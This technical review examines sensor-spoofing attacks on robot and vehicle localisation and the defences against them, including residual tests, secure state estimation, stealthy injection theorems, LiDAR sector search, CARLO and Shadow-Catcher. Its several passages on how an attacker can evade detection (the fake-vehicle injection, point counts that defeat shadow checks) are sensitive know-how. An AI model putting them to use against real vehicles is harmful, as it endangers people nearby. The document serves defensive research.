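At 10 scans a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, so a vehicle that brakes at every alarm would brake needlessly every 10 seconds on average. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) warns that frequent false alarms overload operators and lower their trust in the robot.

For a measurement with two values, the chance that a healthy sensor's score exceeds T is e^(−T/2). At ten tests a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to a chance of 1 in 36,000 per test, so T must be 2 ln 36,000, or about 21. The table shows the drawbacks of a higher threshold.

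| False-alarm rate per scan | False alarms per hour | Threshold T | Steady bias that reaches T, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 360 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 | 21.0 | 4.6 |

Reducing false alarms from 360 an hour to one therefore raises the steady bias that can go undetected from 3.0 to about 4.6 standard deviations. For a residual with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, that is an increase from 6 to about 9 centimetres. The limit is not sharp, because noise pushes a bias equal to the threshold over it in roughly half the scans.

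Requiring two alarms in a row is often a better trade-off. Guo and colleagues do this to detect sensor attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test. If the errors in successive scans are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.0025%, which gives about 0.9 an hour at 10 scans a second. The threshold for a residual with two values is then only 10.6, which corresponds to a bias of 3.3 standard deviations, but detection takes one scan longer. Errors are often not independent, however, because a bump in the floor or a mistake in the map can affect many scans in a row. An attacker who corrupts only every second scan would also never trigger the rule.

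### Adding up small errors

Under both of these rules, old residuals soon stop affecting the result. A residual of one standard deviation is normal in a single scan, but an average of one standard deviation over a minute is not. A cumulative sum can detect such a small, persistent bias.

Divide each residual by its standard deviation to get e_k. Then calculate

G_k = max(0, G_{k−1} + e_k − κ)

and raise an alarm when G_k exceeds a limit H. The allowance κ is usually half the smallest bias that the designer wants to catch. In normal operation e_k averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. A bias larger than κ makes it climb. A second sum, with the sign of e_k reversed, catches errors in the other direction.

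With κ = 0.5 and H = 9.3, the two sums together give about one false alarm an hour at 10 scans a second. A bias of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 per scan to one of the sums, which therefore reaches the limit after about 19 scans. The next table compares average detection delays for a single measured distance, with both tests set to one false alarm an hour. The figures come from standard approximations and assume independent Gaussian errors.

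| Steady bias, in standard deviations | Delay of a single-scan test | Delay of a cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 1 | 2.3 minutes | 1.9 seconds |
| 2 | 7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 4 | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The cumulative sum detects small biases far faster but has no advantage for large ones. It suits slow faults such as a slightly shifted mounting. It is less suitable as the only defence against a phantom in front of a fast car, because a car at 60 km/h covers 32 metres in 1.9 seconds.

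The prediction must also be independent of the sensor under test. Otherwise the Kalman filter's estimate follows the bias and the cumulative sum of residuals stops growing. Predicting from other sensors avoids this. Dead reckoning works for a short time, but its drift is also a small persistent bias and will eventually set off the alarm.

### How many sensors must be honest

After a test finds a fault, the vehicle still needs a correct pose. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012, published in a journal in 2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked out when recovering one is possible. They assume a linear system with known equations, no noise and an unknown starting state. The attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of sensors and can make them report any values.

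Under these assumptions, software can recover the state despite q attacked sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. For example, if four sensors measure the same position and two report 10 metres while two report 12, either pair could be the attacked one, and no calculation can determine which. If three report 10 and one reports 12, a single attacked sensor is enough to explain the disagreement. Recovery therefore requires that fewer than half the sensors are attacked. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit, which means they can tolerate one attacked sensor out of three or four, and two out of five.

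A robot may tolerate fewer attacked sensors than the limit allows when its sensors measure different things. Suppose a stationary robot has five sensors, but only two of them measure its heading. If those two give different headings, the other three can't show which is wrong, so the robot can't tolerate an attack on even one of the two. Similarly, five numbers from one LiDAR don't count as five separate sensors if an attacker controls its firmware, because the attacker can change all five.

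In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014; journal version 2017), Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues assume a linear system, measurement noise with a known maximum size, and at most s attacked sensors. Their software searches for a state that agrees, to within the noise, with all but at most s of the sensors. Without noise, the solution with the fewest attacked sensors is unique exactly when the sensors left after removing any 2s of them can still determine the state. With noise, the estimated state is correct only to within a tolerance.

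Checking every combination of sensors slows down quickly as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues replace the search with an easier optimisation problem, which works only under stricter conditions. This kind of shortcut sometimes gave wrong answers in experiments by Shoukry and colleagues. Their method uses logical reasoning to rule out many combinations at once. In simulations, it ran about ten times faster than alternative techniques.

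In the Khepera experiments, the software found two bad sensors out of three. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst case, because the two sensors' false readings did not agree with each other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could make a wrong hypothesis as likely as the true one. For example, two corrupted sensors might report the path that a robot with a faulty wheel would take. The third sensor's correct readings would contradict them and trigger an alarm, but the software might identify the wrong part as faulty. One uncorrupted sensor can be enough for detection, but identification and recovery generally need more.

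### Attacks that no residual test can find

If the attacker controls every sensor, even detection can fail. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli published an early result of this kind in 2010, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and chi-square tests. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) summarises this and later work as showing that an attacker who knows all of a system's equations and settings can push it far off course without an alarm if the system is unstable without its controller.

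Khazraei and Pajic extend this to nonlinear systems and to every possible detector. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's chance of a true alarm ever exceeds its chance of a false alarm by more than ε. With a very small ε, the best detector is hardly better than guessing. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The attacker can alter the data from all the sensors, and knows the motion and measurement models, the true state and the control commands.
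- The noise is Gaussian.
- With the controller running, two copies of the system that start in different states and experience the same noise converge exponentially fast.
- Without feedback, two copies that start almost identically can drift arbitrarily far apart under the same commands.
- A small change in the state or the sensor data causes only a proportionately small change in the measurements and in the controller's internal state.

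Under these conditions an attacker can make ε as small as desired and still cause an arbitrarily large deviation. The method is to invent a fake vehicle whose state differs from the true one by a tiny amount s, and to report what the sensors would measure on the fake:

false measurement = h(x − s) + v

The attacker then updates s at every step with the real motion model, so the fake vehicle obeys the same physics and has the same noise as a healthy one, and its residuals look normal. The controller keeps the fake vehicle on course while the real one drifts away. If the gap between them grows by 10% at each step, it goes from 1 millimetre to 1 metre in 73 steps, or about 7 seconds at 10 steps a second. A smaller initial gap is harder to detect but takes longer to do damage.

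This is a worst case, and some of its assumptions are hard to meet. For example, a drone may tip over without its controller, but a stationary wheeled robot does not drift away. However, the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a hidden attack may still be possible when they fail. Georgia Tech describes a symmetry-based attack on mobile robots that uses reflection and scaling. A mirrored path obeys the same motion equations as the original, so if an attacker mirrors both the wheel commands and the reported positions, every residual stays normal.

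*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) proves a similar theorem for vehicles that use a neural network to extract their state from camera images or LiDAR scans. The theorem assumes that the controller returns the vehicle exponentially fast to its operating point, that the vehicle is sufficiently unstable without control, and that the equations are smooth. It also assumes that the attacker knows the system and can estimate its true state with a small enough error. Under these assumptions, it gives a probability that the attack succeeds rather than guaranteeing it. A controller that returns the vehicle to its course faster makes the conditions for a hidden attack easier to meet.

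For a LiDAR, the attacker would have to replace the whole scan with what the sensor would have recorded from the fake pose, and keep the other sensors' data consistent with it. Khazraei and colleagues note that injecting laser points may not achieve this, and suggest that the attacker could alter the sensor's firmware or intercept its data instead. An attacker who relies on light usually controls only part of the scan, and the returns outside that part can still be inconsistent with the false ones.

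## Finding and removing the attacked sector of a 2D scan

When an attacker controls only part of a scan, the rest can show where the vehicle is and which returns are false. Zhang and colleagues based their 2022 method, the one that guided the simulated delivery drone, on this idea. They assume the attacker can falsify some motion sensors, but the others are still enough to determine the pose. They also assume the attacker can add false LiDAR returns only within a sector about 8 degrees wide, and that the vehicle has a 2D map made in advance.

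### From motion sensors to expected scans

The software runs a separate Kalman filter for each chosen subset of the motion sensors that can determine the pose by itself. The drone had two inertial units, so the software ran two filters. If one subset contains only clean sensors, its pose estimate is sound, but the software must use the LiDAR scan to identify which estimate that is.

For each estimate, the software computes the scan that the LiDAR should record there:

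1. Place a virtual LiDAR at the estimated pose and divide the circle around it into narrow slices, one per beam.
2. Set the range in every slice to the sensor's maximum.
3. Convert the map's points into ranges and angles as seen from the virtual LiDAR.
4. In each slice, keep only the nearest map point, since it would hide anything behind it.
5. Delete the slices that contain no map point.

This works only if the map's points are close together. A one-degree slice is 8.7 centimetres wide at a distance of 5 metres. If the points on a wall are 20 centimetres apart, many slices contain none of them and get their range from whatever is behind the wall. Filotheou avoids this by joining the map's points with lines before tracing the rays.

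### Scoring the match

The software then aligns the actual scan with the expected one by a common form of scan matching, the normal distributions transform (NDT). It divides the expected scan into square cells and describes the points in each cell by their mean q and covariance V. It then looks for the shift r that gives the actual points p the highest score:

L(r) = Σ exp(−(p_i − r − q_i)ᵀ V_i⁻¹ (p_i − r − q_i) / 2)

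A point that lands on its cell's mean adds 1 to the score. A point one standard deviation away adds 0.61, and one three standard deviations away adds only 0.01. A perfect match of n points therefore scores n, and the loss is the shortfall:

ζ = n − L(r)

Noise causes some loss even in a clean scan. If noise moves each point by at most w, the loss cannot exceed

ζ̄ = n − Σ exp(−w² λ_i / 2)

where λ_i is the largest eigenvalue of V_i⁻¹, or one divided by the smallest variance in the cell. Zhang and colleagues use ζ̄ as the threshold. A larger loss means that something other than noise has affected the match.

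For a LiDAR with 360 beams one degree apart, noise of at most 3 centimetres, and cells with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in every direction, each point can lose at most 1 − exp(−0.03² × 100 / 2), or 0.044. The threshold for all 360 points is therefore 15.8. If an attacker replaces 10 degrees of the scan with a phantom, the 10 false returns match nothing and lose 1 each. If the other 350 points have a typical error of 1 centimetre, they lose about 0.005 each, or 1.7 altogether. The total loss of 11.7 is below the threshold, so the attack raises no alarm.

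In this example the attacker would need 15 false returns to cross the threshold, so the 8-degree attack the method assumes would always go undetected. The threshold is loose because it allows for the largest possible error at every point at once, while most errors in a real scan are much smaller. With independent Gaussian errors of 1 centimetre, a clean scan loses 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.13. A threshold of 5 would easily catch the phantom and still leave a wide margin for noise.

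The threshold formula can also be too strict. Its proof treats a point's distance from the cell's mean as pure noise, but the points on a wall are spread along the length of the cell. Evenly spread points lose about a third of their score on average, even without noise. A clean scan of 360 such points would lose about 120 from its score and trigger an alarm every time. It is safer to set the threshold from losses measured on clean scans at the site.

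### Leaving out one sector at a time

If the whole scan doesn't match, the software divides it into equal sectors. It removes the first sector from the actual and expected scans, matches what is left and calculates the loss again. If the loss is still too high, it restores that sector and tries the next one. It stops at the first sector whose removal brings the loss below the threshold.

With a threshold of 5, this works well in the example above. Removing a clean 10-degree sector leaves all 10 false returns in place and the loss at about 11.7, while removing the attacked sector reduces the loss to 1.7. With the original formula, however, the threshold for the remaining 350 points is 15.4, so the search would accept the first sector it tried, and the phantom would remain in the scan unless that sector happened to be the attacked one. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss is low after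 the search, but not that the search removes the false returns. Trying every sector and choosing the one whose removal gives the lowest loss would be more reliable.

With fixed sectors, a phantom can also lie across the boundary between two sectors, so that neither contains all of it. Overlapping sectors solve this. For example, sectors 20 degrees wide that start every 10 degrees will contain any phantom up to 10 degrees wide, but removing a 20-degree sector discards twice as much of the scan as removing a 10-degree one.

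The software keeps a pose estimate if it meets either of two criteria:

- *Whole scan*: the shift satisfies ‖r‖ ≤ θ and the loss satisfies ζ ≤ ζ̄.
- *Scan with one sector removed*: the new shift and the new loss satisfy the same two limits.

Here θ is the smallest of the error bounds calculated for the filters. An estimate that is 20 metres off fails whether or not the matching works, because the shift is about 20 metres if the matching finds the right alignment, and the loss is high if it doesn't. An attacker can still move an estimate by up to θ without making it fail.

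The software can miss a phantom because of the order of its checks. At each time step, it first computes a steering command from every pose estimate and looks for one command close enough to all of these. It runs the sector search only if it finds none. If the search does not resolve the conflict, the software discards the estimates whose sensor readings differ most from their own predictions. A phantom alone does not make the two inertial units disagree, so it would never trigger the search. A vehicle that also uses the LiDAR to avoid obstacles should therefore check every scan.

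A full search with 36 sectors and two pose estimates needs up to 72 scan matches. Filotheou measured 195 to 307 milliseconds for one NDT match of 360-beam scans on a single processor thread, so 72 matches would take 14 to 22 seconds. His own matching method took at most 25 milliseconds, which would reduce the search to under 2 seconds, but it requires a known heading.

### The drone study

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the simulated drone in two scenarios. In one, the earlier example, the attacker shifted one inertial unit by 20 metres and added a false obstacle, here across 10 degrees of the scan. In the other, the attacker shifted the inertial unit but left the LiDAR alone, and the second unit's estimate matched the whole scan.

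The drone stayed safe, while the baseline, which steered by the falsified unit alone, flew into the unsafe area. This shows that the steps can work together but is weak evidence of how well they detect attacks. The study gives no detection or false-alarm rates and compares only one flight path per controller. A 20-metre error is also an easy case. If it appeared suddenly, an ordinary chi-square test on the inertial unit would probably catch it without a LiDAR. A half-metre bias that grew slowly would be a harder test.

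### The safe controller and its guarantee

Removing bad data still leaves some error in the pose, so the controller has to be safe for any error up to a known limit. Zhang and colleagues assume that the normal steering command depends linearly on the pose, through a matrix K. A pose error of at most e then changes the command by at most ‖K‖e. If the vehicle stays safe for any command within a distance ξ of the ideal one, the controller can use the remaining ξ − ‖K‖e to reconcile the commands from different estimates.

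To show that the vehicle does stay safe, they use a *barrier certificate*. This is a function B that gives every state a number of zero or more, roughly a measure of danger. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is at most γ in the safe region, where γ is less than 1.
- B is at least 1 in the unsafe region.
- From one step to the next, the expected value of B rises by at most c, for every command within ξ of the ideal one.

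The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least 1 − γ − cT. The expected value of B starts at γ or less and rises to at most γ + cT. If that limit is 0.02, the probability that B is 1 or more is at most 2%, because B is never negative. A stronger version of this argument covers the whole period, not just the final step.

For γ = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.98 over 1,000 steps and 0.89 over 10,000, which at 10 steps a second take less than 2 minutes and about 17 minutes. The guarantee reaches zero after 99,000 steps, or 2 hours and 45 minutes. The vehicle may still be safe then, because these certificates give only a lower limit on the probability, and the true value can be much higher (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025). Their paper, *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, proposes less conservative conditions that give tighter limits.

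The bound comes from Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani's *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019). They note that the guarantee has no time limit if c is zero, but a function with c = 0 is harder to find. For some systems, no certificate exists at all.

Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of the result also has a flaw. In their procedure for computing B, the safe and unsafe regions share a boundary, where B would have to be both at most γ and at least 1, which is impossible. Jagtap and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring B to be at most γ only in the states where the vehicle may start. Leaving a buffer zone between the two regions would also work.

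The guarantee also requires that the filters' errors stay within their bounds and that scan matching succeeds at every step. The matching may fail if even the sound estimate is far off, and the software could then discard that estimate along with the false one. *Robust and Fast 3D Scan Alignment using Mutual Information* (2017) tested starting errors of 1 to 10 metres and found that a 3D version of NDT fails to converge as the error grows, because the score jumps when points cross cell boundaries.

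### Corridors

The proof assumes that the shift found by scan matching is the true error of the pose estimate. This is reasonable in a room with corners and furniture, but not in a long, plain corridor. *Enhanced Laser-Scan Matching with Online Error Estimation for Highway and Tunnel Driving* (2022) explains that scans taken at two places along a featureless wall look the same. Scan matching can therefore determine the vehicle's heading and its distance from each wall, but not its position along the corridor.

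NDT then tends to stay near its starting position. In simulations for *ICET Online Accuracy Characterization for Geometry-Based Laser Scan Matching* (2023), it began with a position error of 12.5 centimetres and still had an error of 10.4 centimetres along such a wall. *Robust Lifelong Indoor LiDAR Localization using the Area Graph* (2023) describes the same behaviour in another common matching method, which pairs each scan point with the nearest point on the map.

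If an attacker shifts one inertial unit's position estimate by 5 metres along the corridor, the expected scan at the false position looks the same as at the true one, so the matching finds almost no shift and almost no loss. Both estimates meet the first criterion, although one is wrong. The software must then rely on the difference between each unit's readings and its own predictions. A slowly growing bias keeps this difference small.

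Corridors cause large errors even without an attacker. *FUSE* (2026) compares five methods, all given 3D LiDAR data, on a 418-metre corridor loop. Four finished with position errors between 1.6 and 8.2 metres, and the fifth gave no usable result.

A designer can at least make the software recognise the problem. *LiLi* (2026), tested in a curved tunnel 260 metres long, identifies the direction in which the scan gives no information and uses wheel measurements for that direction instead. This helps fault detection only if the wheel sensors are not also under suspicion. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) uses places where the shape of the walls changes as landmarks, so the position along the corridor still comes from the LiDAR. Without such landmarks, the software should record that the scan cannot confirm the position, rather than accept the estimate.

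### People and other moving obstacles

People, like the new crane in the earlier example, are not on the map, so the search treats them as phantoms. If one person is nearby, the search removes the sector that contains them and the software still accepts the pose estimate. But when there are people on several sides, removing any one sector leaves people in the rest of the scan, so the software may reject every estimate.

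*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) reports on a robot that guided visitors through a museum in Bonn. People surrounded it so closely that they corrupted more than half of its laser readings for long periods. When the software used all readings from a 4.8-hour recording, it lost track of the robot's position for 26.8% of the time.

Filtering individual readings reduced this to about 1%. One filter discarded readings that were almost certainly shorter than expected from the map, since an unmapped object can only shorten a reading by blocking the view of what is behind it. Unlike the sector search, this filter can handle any number of people in any direction. It can't distinguish a person from a phantom, but that doesn't matter if it is only used to find the pose.

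Another filter kept only the readings that agreed with the robot's current position estimate. It worked as well as the first filter in normal operation but badly after a large position error. When the researchers artificially moved the robot in a recording from the nearly empty museum, this filter took about 30 minutes on average to find the position again, compared with about 3 minutes for the first. The sector search carries a similar risk because it also discards data that disagree with an estimate, so it must have a limit on how much it can discard.

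### An 80-degree attack

The 80-degree injections against stationary sensors are ten times as wide as Zhang and colleagues assumed. If the software removes 10 degrees of the scan, 70 false returns remain and the loss is about 71, far above even the loose threshold of 15.4. The loss stays above the threshold whichever sector the software removes, so it detects the attack but cannot isolate it. It also rejects the pose estimate, even though the estimate is sound.

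Wider sectors would help, because a 90-degree sector that moves in steps of 10 degrees will contain any attack up to 80 degrees wide, and the search still needs only 36 matches per estimate. Removing any eight of the 36 narrow sectors would also cover attacks from several directions, but it would mean trying about 30 million combinations. Both methods discard about a quarter of the scan. The rest may well be enough to find the pose in a room, but in a corridor the missing part may contain the only doorway that shows how far along the vehicle is.

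A wide attack can also target the matching itself. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) injected false returns from the directions to which scan matching was most vulnerable, causing position errors of at least 4.2 metres in three localisation systems on real vehicles. If the false returns pull the match towards the wrong pose, the true walls may be what mismatches, and the search could remove them instead of the false returns. When Nagata and colleagues detect an attack on the pose, they stop using the LiDAR to estimate it and switch to dead reckoning. This avoids the search, but the position then drifts for as long as the attack lasts.

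### When the removed sector holds a real obstacle

A 10-degree sector is 2.2 metres wide at 12.8 metres, the distance of the false obstacle in the drone study, so a person could easily stand inside it. That person might have caused the mismatch, an attacker might have placed a phantom in front of them, or the search might have stopped at the wrong sector. In each case, a vehicle that treats the removed sector as empty space could hit them.

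The drone did not face this danger, because its controller took the unsafe region from the map, not the scan, so deleting returns could not remove a building from that region. For the same reason, the safety guarantee covers only obstacles that were on the map.

A vehicle that shares its space with people should therefore use the reduced scan only to find its pose. When avoiding obstacles, it should treat the removed sector as unknown and slow down or steer away from it. Zhang and colleagues (2023) are similarly cautious about hidden areas and count the ground behind an obstacle as occupied, because the LiDAR cannot detect what is there. However, treating a removed sector as unknown lets an attacker stop the vehicle by causing it to remove the sector straight ahead.

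## Checking a 3D LiDAR by its own pulses, shadows and successive scans

The sector search can't distinguish a real person from a phantom object, because neither is on the map. Other checks on a 3D LiDAR need no map or second sensor. The sensor can check whether the light it receives came from its own laser. Software can then check whether an object blocks the beams that should hit it, and whether the object also appeared in earlier scans.

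### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

To make a phantom appear closer to the vehicle than the attacker is, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire. If someone 10 metres away answers a pulse as soon as it arrives, the false return appears at 10 metres, and any delay makes it appear farther away. To place a phantom nearer than that, the attacker must send light before the pulse arrives. The equipment in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* detects one pulse, waits for a set delay and fires during the LiDAR's later measurements. The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) also depends on a constant firing sequence.

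A LiDAR can make its next pulse unpredictable by randomly varying its firing time. If the time varies over a span of 200 nanoseconds, a false return meant for one range can land anywhere in a band 30 metres long, so points meant to form a fake car scatter along the line of sight. True ranges stay correct because the sensor measures them from the actual firing time.

A LiDAR can give its pulses a fingerprint, such as two peaks with a particular gap between them, and reject light that lacks the pattern. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) calls randomised pulse shapes probably the most appealing defence against spoofing, because they cost little and work immediately.

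Both features run inside the sensor, so the vehicle's software needs no extra data. Both are also available commercially. Of the nine LiDARs that Guesmi and Shafique compare, five vary their timing: the Leddar Pixell, Ouster OS1-32, Intel L515, Livox Horizon and Robosense Helios. None of the three first-generation Velodyne models does. But the buyer usually can't check how well the feature works, and on the Horizon it gave little protection against injection.

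The road tests with the Livox Horizon and Hesai AT128 showed that neither feature stops jamming. The attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR fires, and a dense enough stream of pulses may match a fingerprint by chance.

Jamming is easier to detect than to prevent. Yoshida and colleagues report that a jamming detector Suzuki and colleagues published in 2025 succeeded at least 90% of the time on a car at cruising speed. Detection shows that part of the scan is unreliable, but not what is in front of the vehicle.

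### Recovering a jammed scan from the waveform

Ordinary noise filters can't restore the missing objects. Yoshida and colleagues tried two filters that delete isolated points, and both removed some of the noise without recovering any object. Only the full waveform still contains the true ranges and the pattern of attack pulses shared by receivers operating at the same time.

The team's neural network, PULSAR-Net, uses this pattern in four steps:

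1. Arrange the waveforms in a block of 32 channels, 1,800 horizontal directions and 800 time steps of one nanosecond each.
2. Label every time step as background, true echo or attack pulse, comparing waveforms across channels, directions and time.
3. Set the parts labelled as attack pulses to zero.
4. Take the strongest remaining peak in each waveform as the return.

Few recordings of jammed waveforms exist, so the researchers simulated them from two public driving datasets, KITTI, recorded with a 64-channel LiDAR in Karlsruhe, and nuScenes, recorded with a 32-channel one. They turned each recorded return into a smooth pulse and added attack pulses about every 100 nanoseconds, with random strength and timing, across the 90 degrees ahead of the vehicle. They used 1,000 scenes from each dataset for training and 100 for testing.

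A return counted as recovered if it lay within half a metre of its original range. Without a defence, about 3% of returns met this criterion. With five lasers firing at once, PULSAR-Net recovered 86% on nuScenes and 90% on KITTI. A much simpler way to remove a shared pattern, subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms, recovered 38% and 30%.

The network depends heavily on several lasers firing at once. With one laser at a time, it still recovered 68% of the returns on nuScenes, but an object detector using them had a mean average precision (a standard score with a maximum of 100) of only 0.9. The score was 63.3 with five lasers and 69.9 without an attack. Five of the nine sensors in Guesmi and Shafique's comparison, including the Horizon, fire one laser at a time.

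To test on real hardware, the researchers worked with a manufacturer to build a LiDAR that fires 96 lasers at once and outputs its waveforms. They jammed it and labelled 3,106 vehicles by hand in 700 scans. PULSAR-Net, trained only on the artificial nuScenes data, restored 92% of the vehicles erased by jamming when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was driven at up to 30.5 km/h.

These 2026 results are impressive for a network that had never processed a real jammed waveform. Still, about one in four erased vehicles stayed missing in tests with motion, and the researchers did not separately measure how often the network creates objects that don't exist. They recommend turning the network on only after a detector finds jamming, and having the vehicle slow down or head for a safe place in the meantime.

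An attacker could defeat the method by sending a different pattern to each receiver. Yoshida and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker would have to aim several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, at a moving sensor from distances such as 100 metres. The attack may be more feasible against a parked car or a slow robot.

The main obstacle for now is that most commercial LiDARs don't output the waveform, so a designer who buys a standard sensor can't add this defence later and has to work with the point cloud. Outputting the waveform would mean handling 46 million values per scan instead of 57,600 ranges. The network can process about 32 scans a second, but that is on a high-end graphics card (an RTX 5090).

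### CARLO: do the beams pass through the object?

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* explains why so few false points can fool an object detector. A real car may produce few returns because it is far away or because something in front hides most of it. Networks learn to recognise such cars but don't learn why returns are missing.

The researchers demonstrated this on three object detectors. They took the returns from 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away, and moved them to between 5 and 8 metres in front of the vehicle. All three detectors still reported every one as a car, in one case from just 38 points. A real car at that distance would have blocked most of the beams in its direction, but here nearly all of them reached the road behind.

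The defence, CARLO, looks for those beams. For every box that the object detector reports, it does the following:

1. Collect all returns from beams that point towards the box.
2. Calculate the share g of these returns that lie behind the box.
3. Accept the object if g is lower than for any known phantom, and reject it if g is higher than for any known real car.
4. In the remaining cases, divide the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and trace each beam from the sensor to its return. Every cell that a beam crosses must be empty.
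5. Calculate the share f of cells that are empty, and reject the object if f reaches a threshold.

Suppose 2,000 returns lie in the direction of a box. If 1,800 of them come from behind it, g is 0.9 and the "car" is almost transparent. If only 100 come from behind it, perhaps through the windows, g is 0.05. The limits for g and f come from real cars in KITTI and 600 artificial phantoms. The threshold for f is halfway between the highest value for real cars and the lowest for phantoms.

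In the 2020 tests on KITTI, attackers could add up to 200 points. With 200 points, CARLO reduced their success rate from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. Averaged over all phantom sizes, the rate fell from about 80% to about 5.5%. CARLO's recall was about 95% and its precision at least 99.5%, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. The precision would be lower in normal driving, where few scans contain a phantom. Tracing beams took about 100 milliseconds per car, but the quick test in steps 2 and 3 settled most cases, so the average was 8.5 milliseconds.

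The team also tested an adaptive attack meant to make the object detector draw a smaller box around the phantom, with less empty space inside. The attack failed, but the attacker could only shift and rotate the phantom as a whole, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker who could rearrange individual points would be a harder test.

CARLO did much worse when *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) later tested it on pedestrians. The g values of real and false pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8, so many of them go to the slower test. In that test, most had an f of zero whether they consisted of all their points or only 60, because a person's box is small and has little empty space. CARLO therefore can't reliably separate real pedestrians from false ones.

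A removal attack causes the opposite problem. When it deletes most of a real object's returns, the few that remain look like a sparse phantom. *You Can't See Me* reports that CARLO then rejects some real objects that the object detector had still found, which helps the attacker.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tested CARLO on scans that vehicles send to one another. An attacker who can edit the whole scan can make sure no beam passes through the phantom. CARLO then did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

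### Shadow-Catcher: is there a shadow behind the object?

A solid object also blocks the beams from reaching the ground behind it. Hau and colleagues checked 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found such a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. The exceptions mostly stood directly in front of something else, like a person beside a parked car.

The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles. If the sensor is at height H and the object has height h, with its far edge at distance d, the shadow on level ground has length

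l = d × h / (H − h)

For an object 1.5 metres high whose far edge is 10 metres from a sensor 2 metres above the ground, the shadow's length is l = 10 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 30 metres, so the ground should produce no returns between 10 and 40 metres in that direction. The length is very sensitive to the object's height. An object 1.6 metres high casts a 40-metre shadow, and one as high as the sensor casts a shadow with no end.

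Things taller than the shadow can still appear above it. In the example, the lowest beam that clears the object is 75 centimetres above the ground at a distance of 25 metres, so the upper part of a signpost there would produce real returns. Shadow-Catcher avoids most of these by examining only the lowest 20 centimetres. It works as follows:

1. Draw lines from the sensor past the corners of the reported box. The outermost two are the sides of the shadow, and the formula gives its length.
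2. Find all returns in the lowest 20 centimetres of this region.
3. Give each return a weight, highest just behind the object and on the centre line, where stray returns are least likely.
4. Combine the weights into a score and flag the object if the score is above 0.2.
5. If it is, decide whether the object is a phantom or a real object whose shadow someone has tampered with.

Let s be how far along the shadow a return lies, from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end, and m how far it lies from the centre line, from 0 to 1 at the side. Its weight is

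w = 0.5^(s/α) × 0.5^(m/α)

where α sets how quickly the weight falls. The smallest possible weight is w₀ = 0.5^(2/α), at a far corner. The score rescales the average weight to run from 0 to 1:

score = (average w − w₀) / (1 − w₀)

With α = 1, a single return just behind the object on the centre line scores 1. One halfway along and halfway to the side scores 0.33, and one in a far corner scores 0. Because the score is an average, one badly placed stray return can flag a real object. This is one reason the final step uses a small classifier based on the number of dense groups of points in the shadow. The ground behind a phantom usually produces several, while a real shadow with a few stray points has few or none.

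Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 KITTI scenes, each with a phantom car, pedestrian or cyclist of at most 200 points placed 5 to 8 metres ahead. It detected 94% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects, taking 3 to 21 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor. Unlike CARLO, it worked about equally well for people and cars. A 6.9% false-alarm rate is high for a moving vehicle. With ten real objects in view and 10 scans a second, it would produce about seven wrong flags a second before the classifier corrects any.

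Attackers could also exploit the check by adding points to a real pedestrian's shadow, so that the software rejects the pedestrian as a phantom. Hau and colleagues calculated that even an attacker who knew the classifier exactly would need to add at least 200 points, which was the most anyone had injected at the time.

### When the attacker has enough points

Each false point replaces the ground return that its beam would have produced. If an attacker takes over every beam that a real object would block, the phantom looks solid and has a complete shadow, so both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher accept it.

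The number of points this takes depends on the distance. In KITTI, a pedestrian 5 to 10 metres away produces 455 returns on average, and one 10 to 15 metres away produces 207. Hau and colleagues therefore claimed protection only up to 10 metres. For cars, CARLO's developers expected their defence to fail at around 1,500 false points.

In stationary tests in 2023, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into a 16-channel sensor, which produces far fewer returns per car than KITTI's. Even the tests against a moving car added about 1,000 points to a scan, more than twice as many as a nearby pedestrian returns. The false people created by Hallyburton and Pajic's malicious firmware also had shadows and a natural point density. The high detection rates reported in 2020 therefore don't apply when a well-equipped attacker targets an older sensor. Mirrors can also create phantoms that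 get past these checks, without any other equipment.

CARLO's developers suggest emergency braking if an attacker can imitate a solid car, because the software cannot tell the imitation from a real one. Braking is safer than driving into a real car, but it lets the attacker stop the vehicle.

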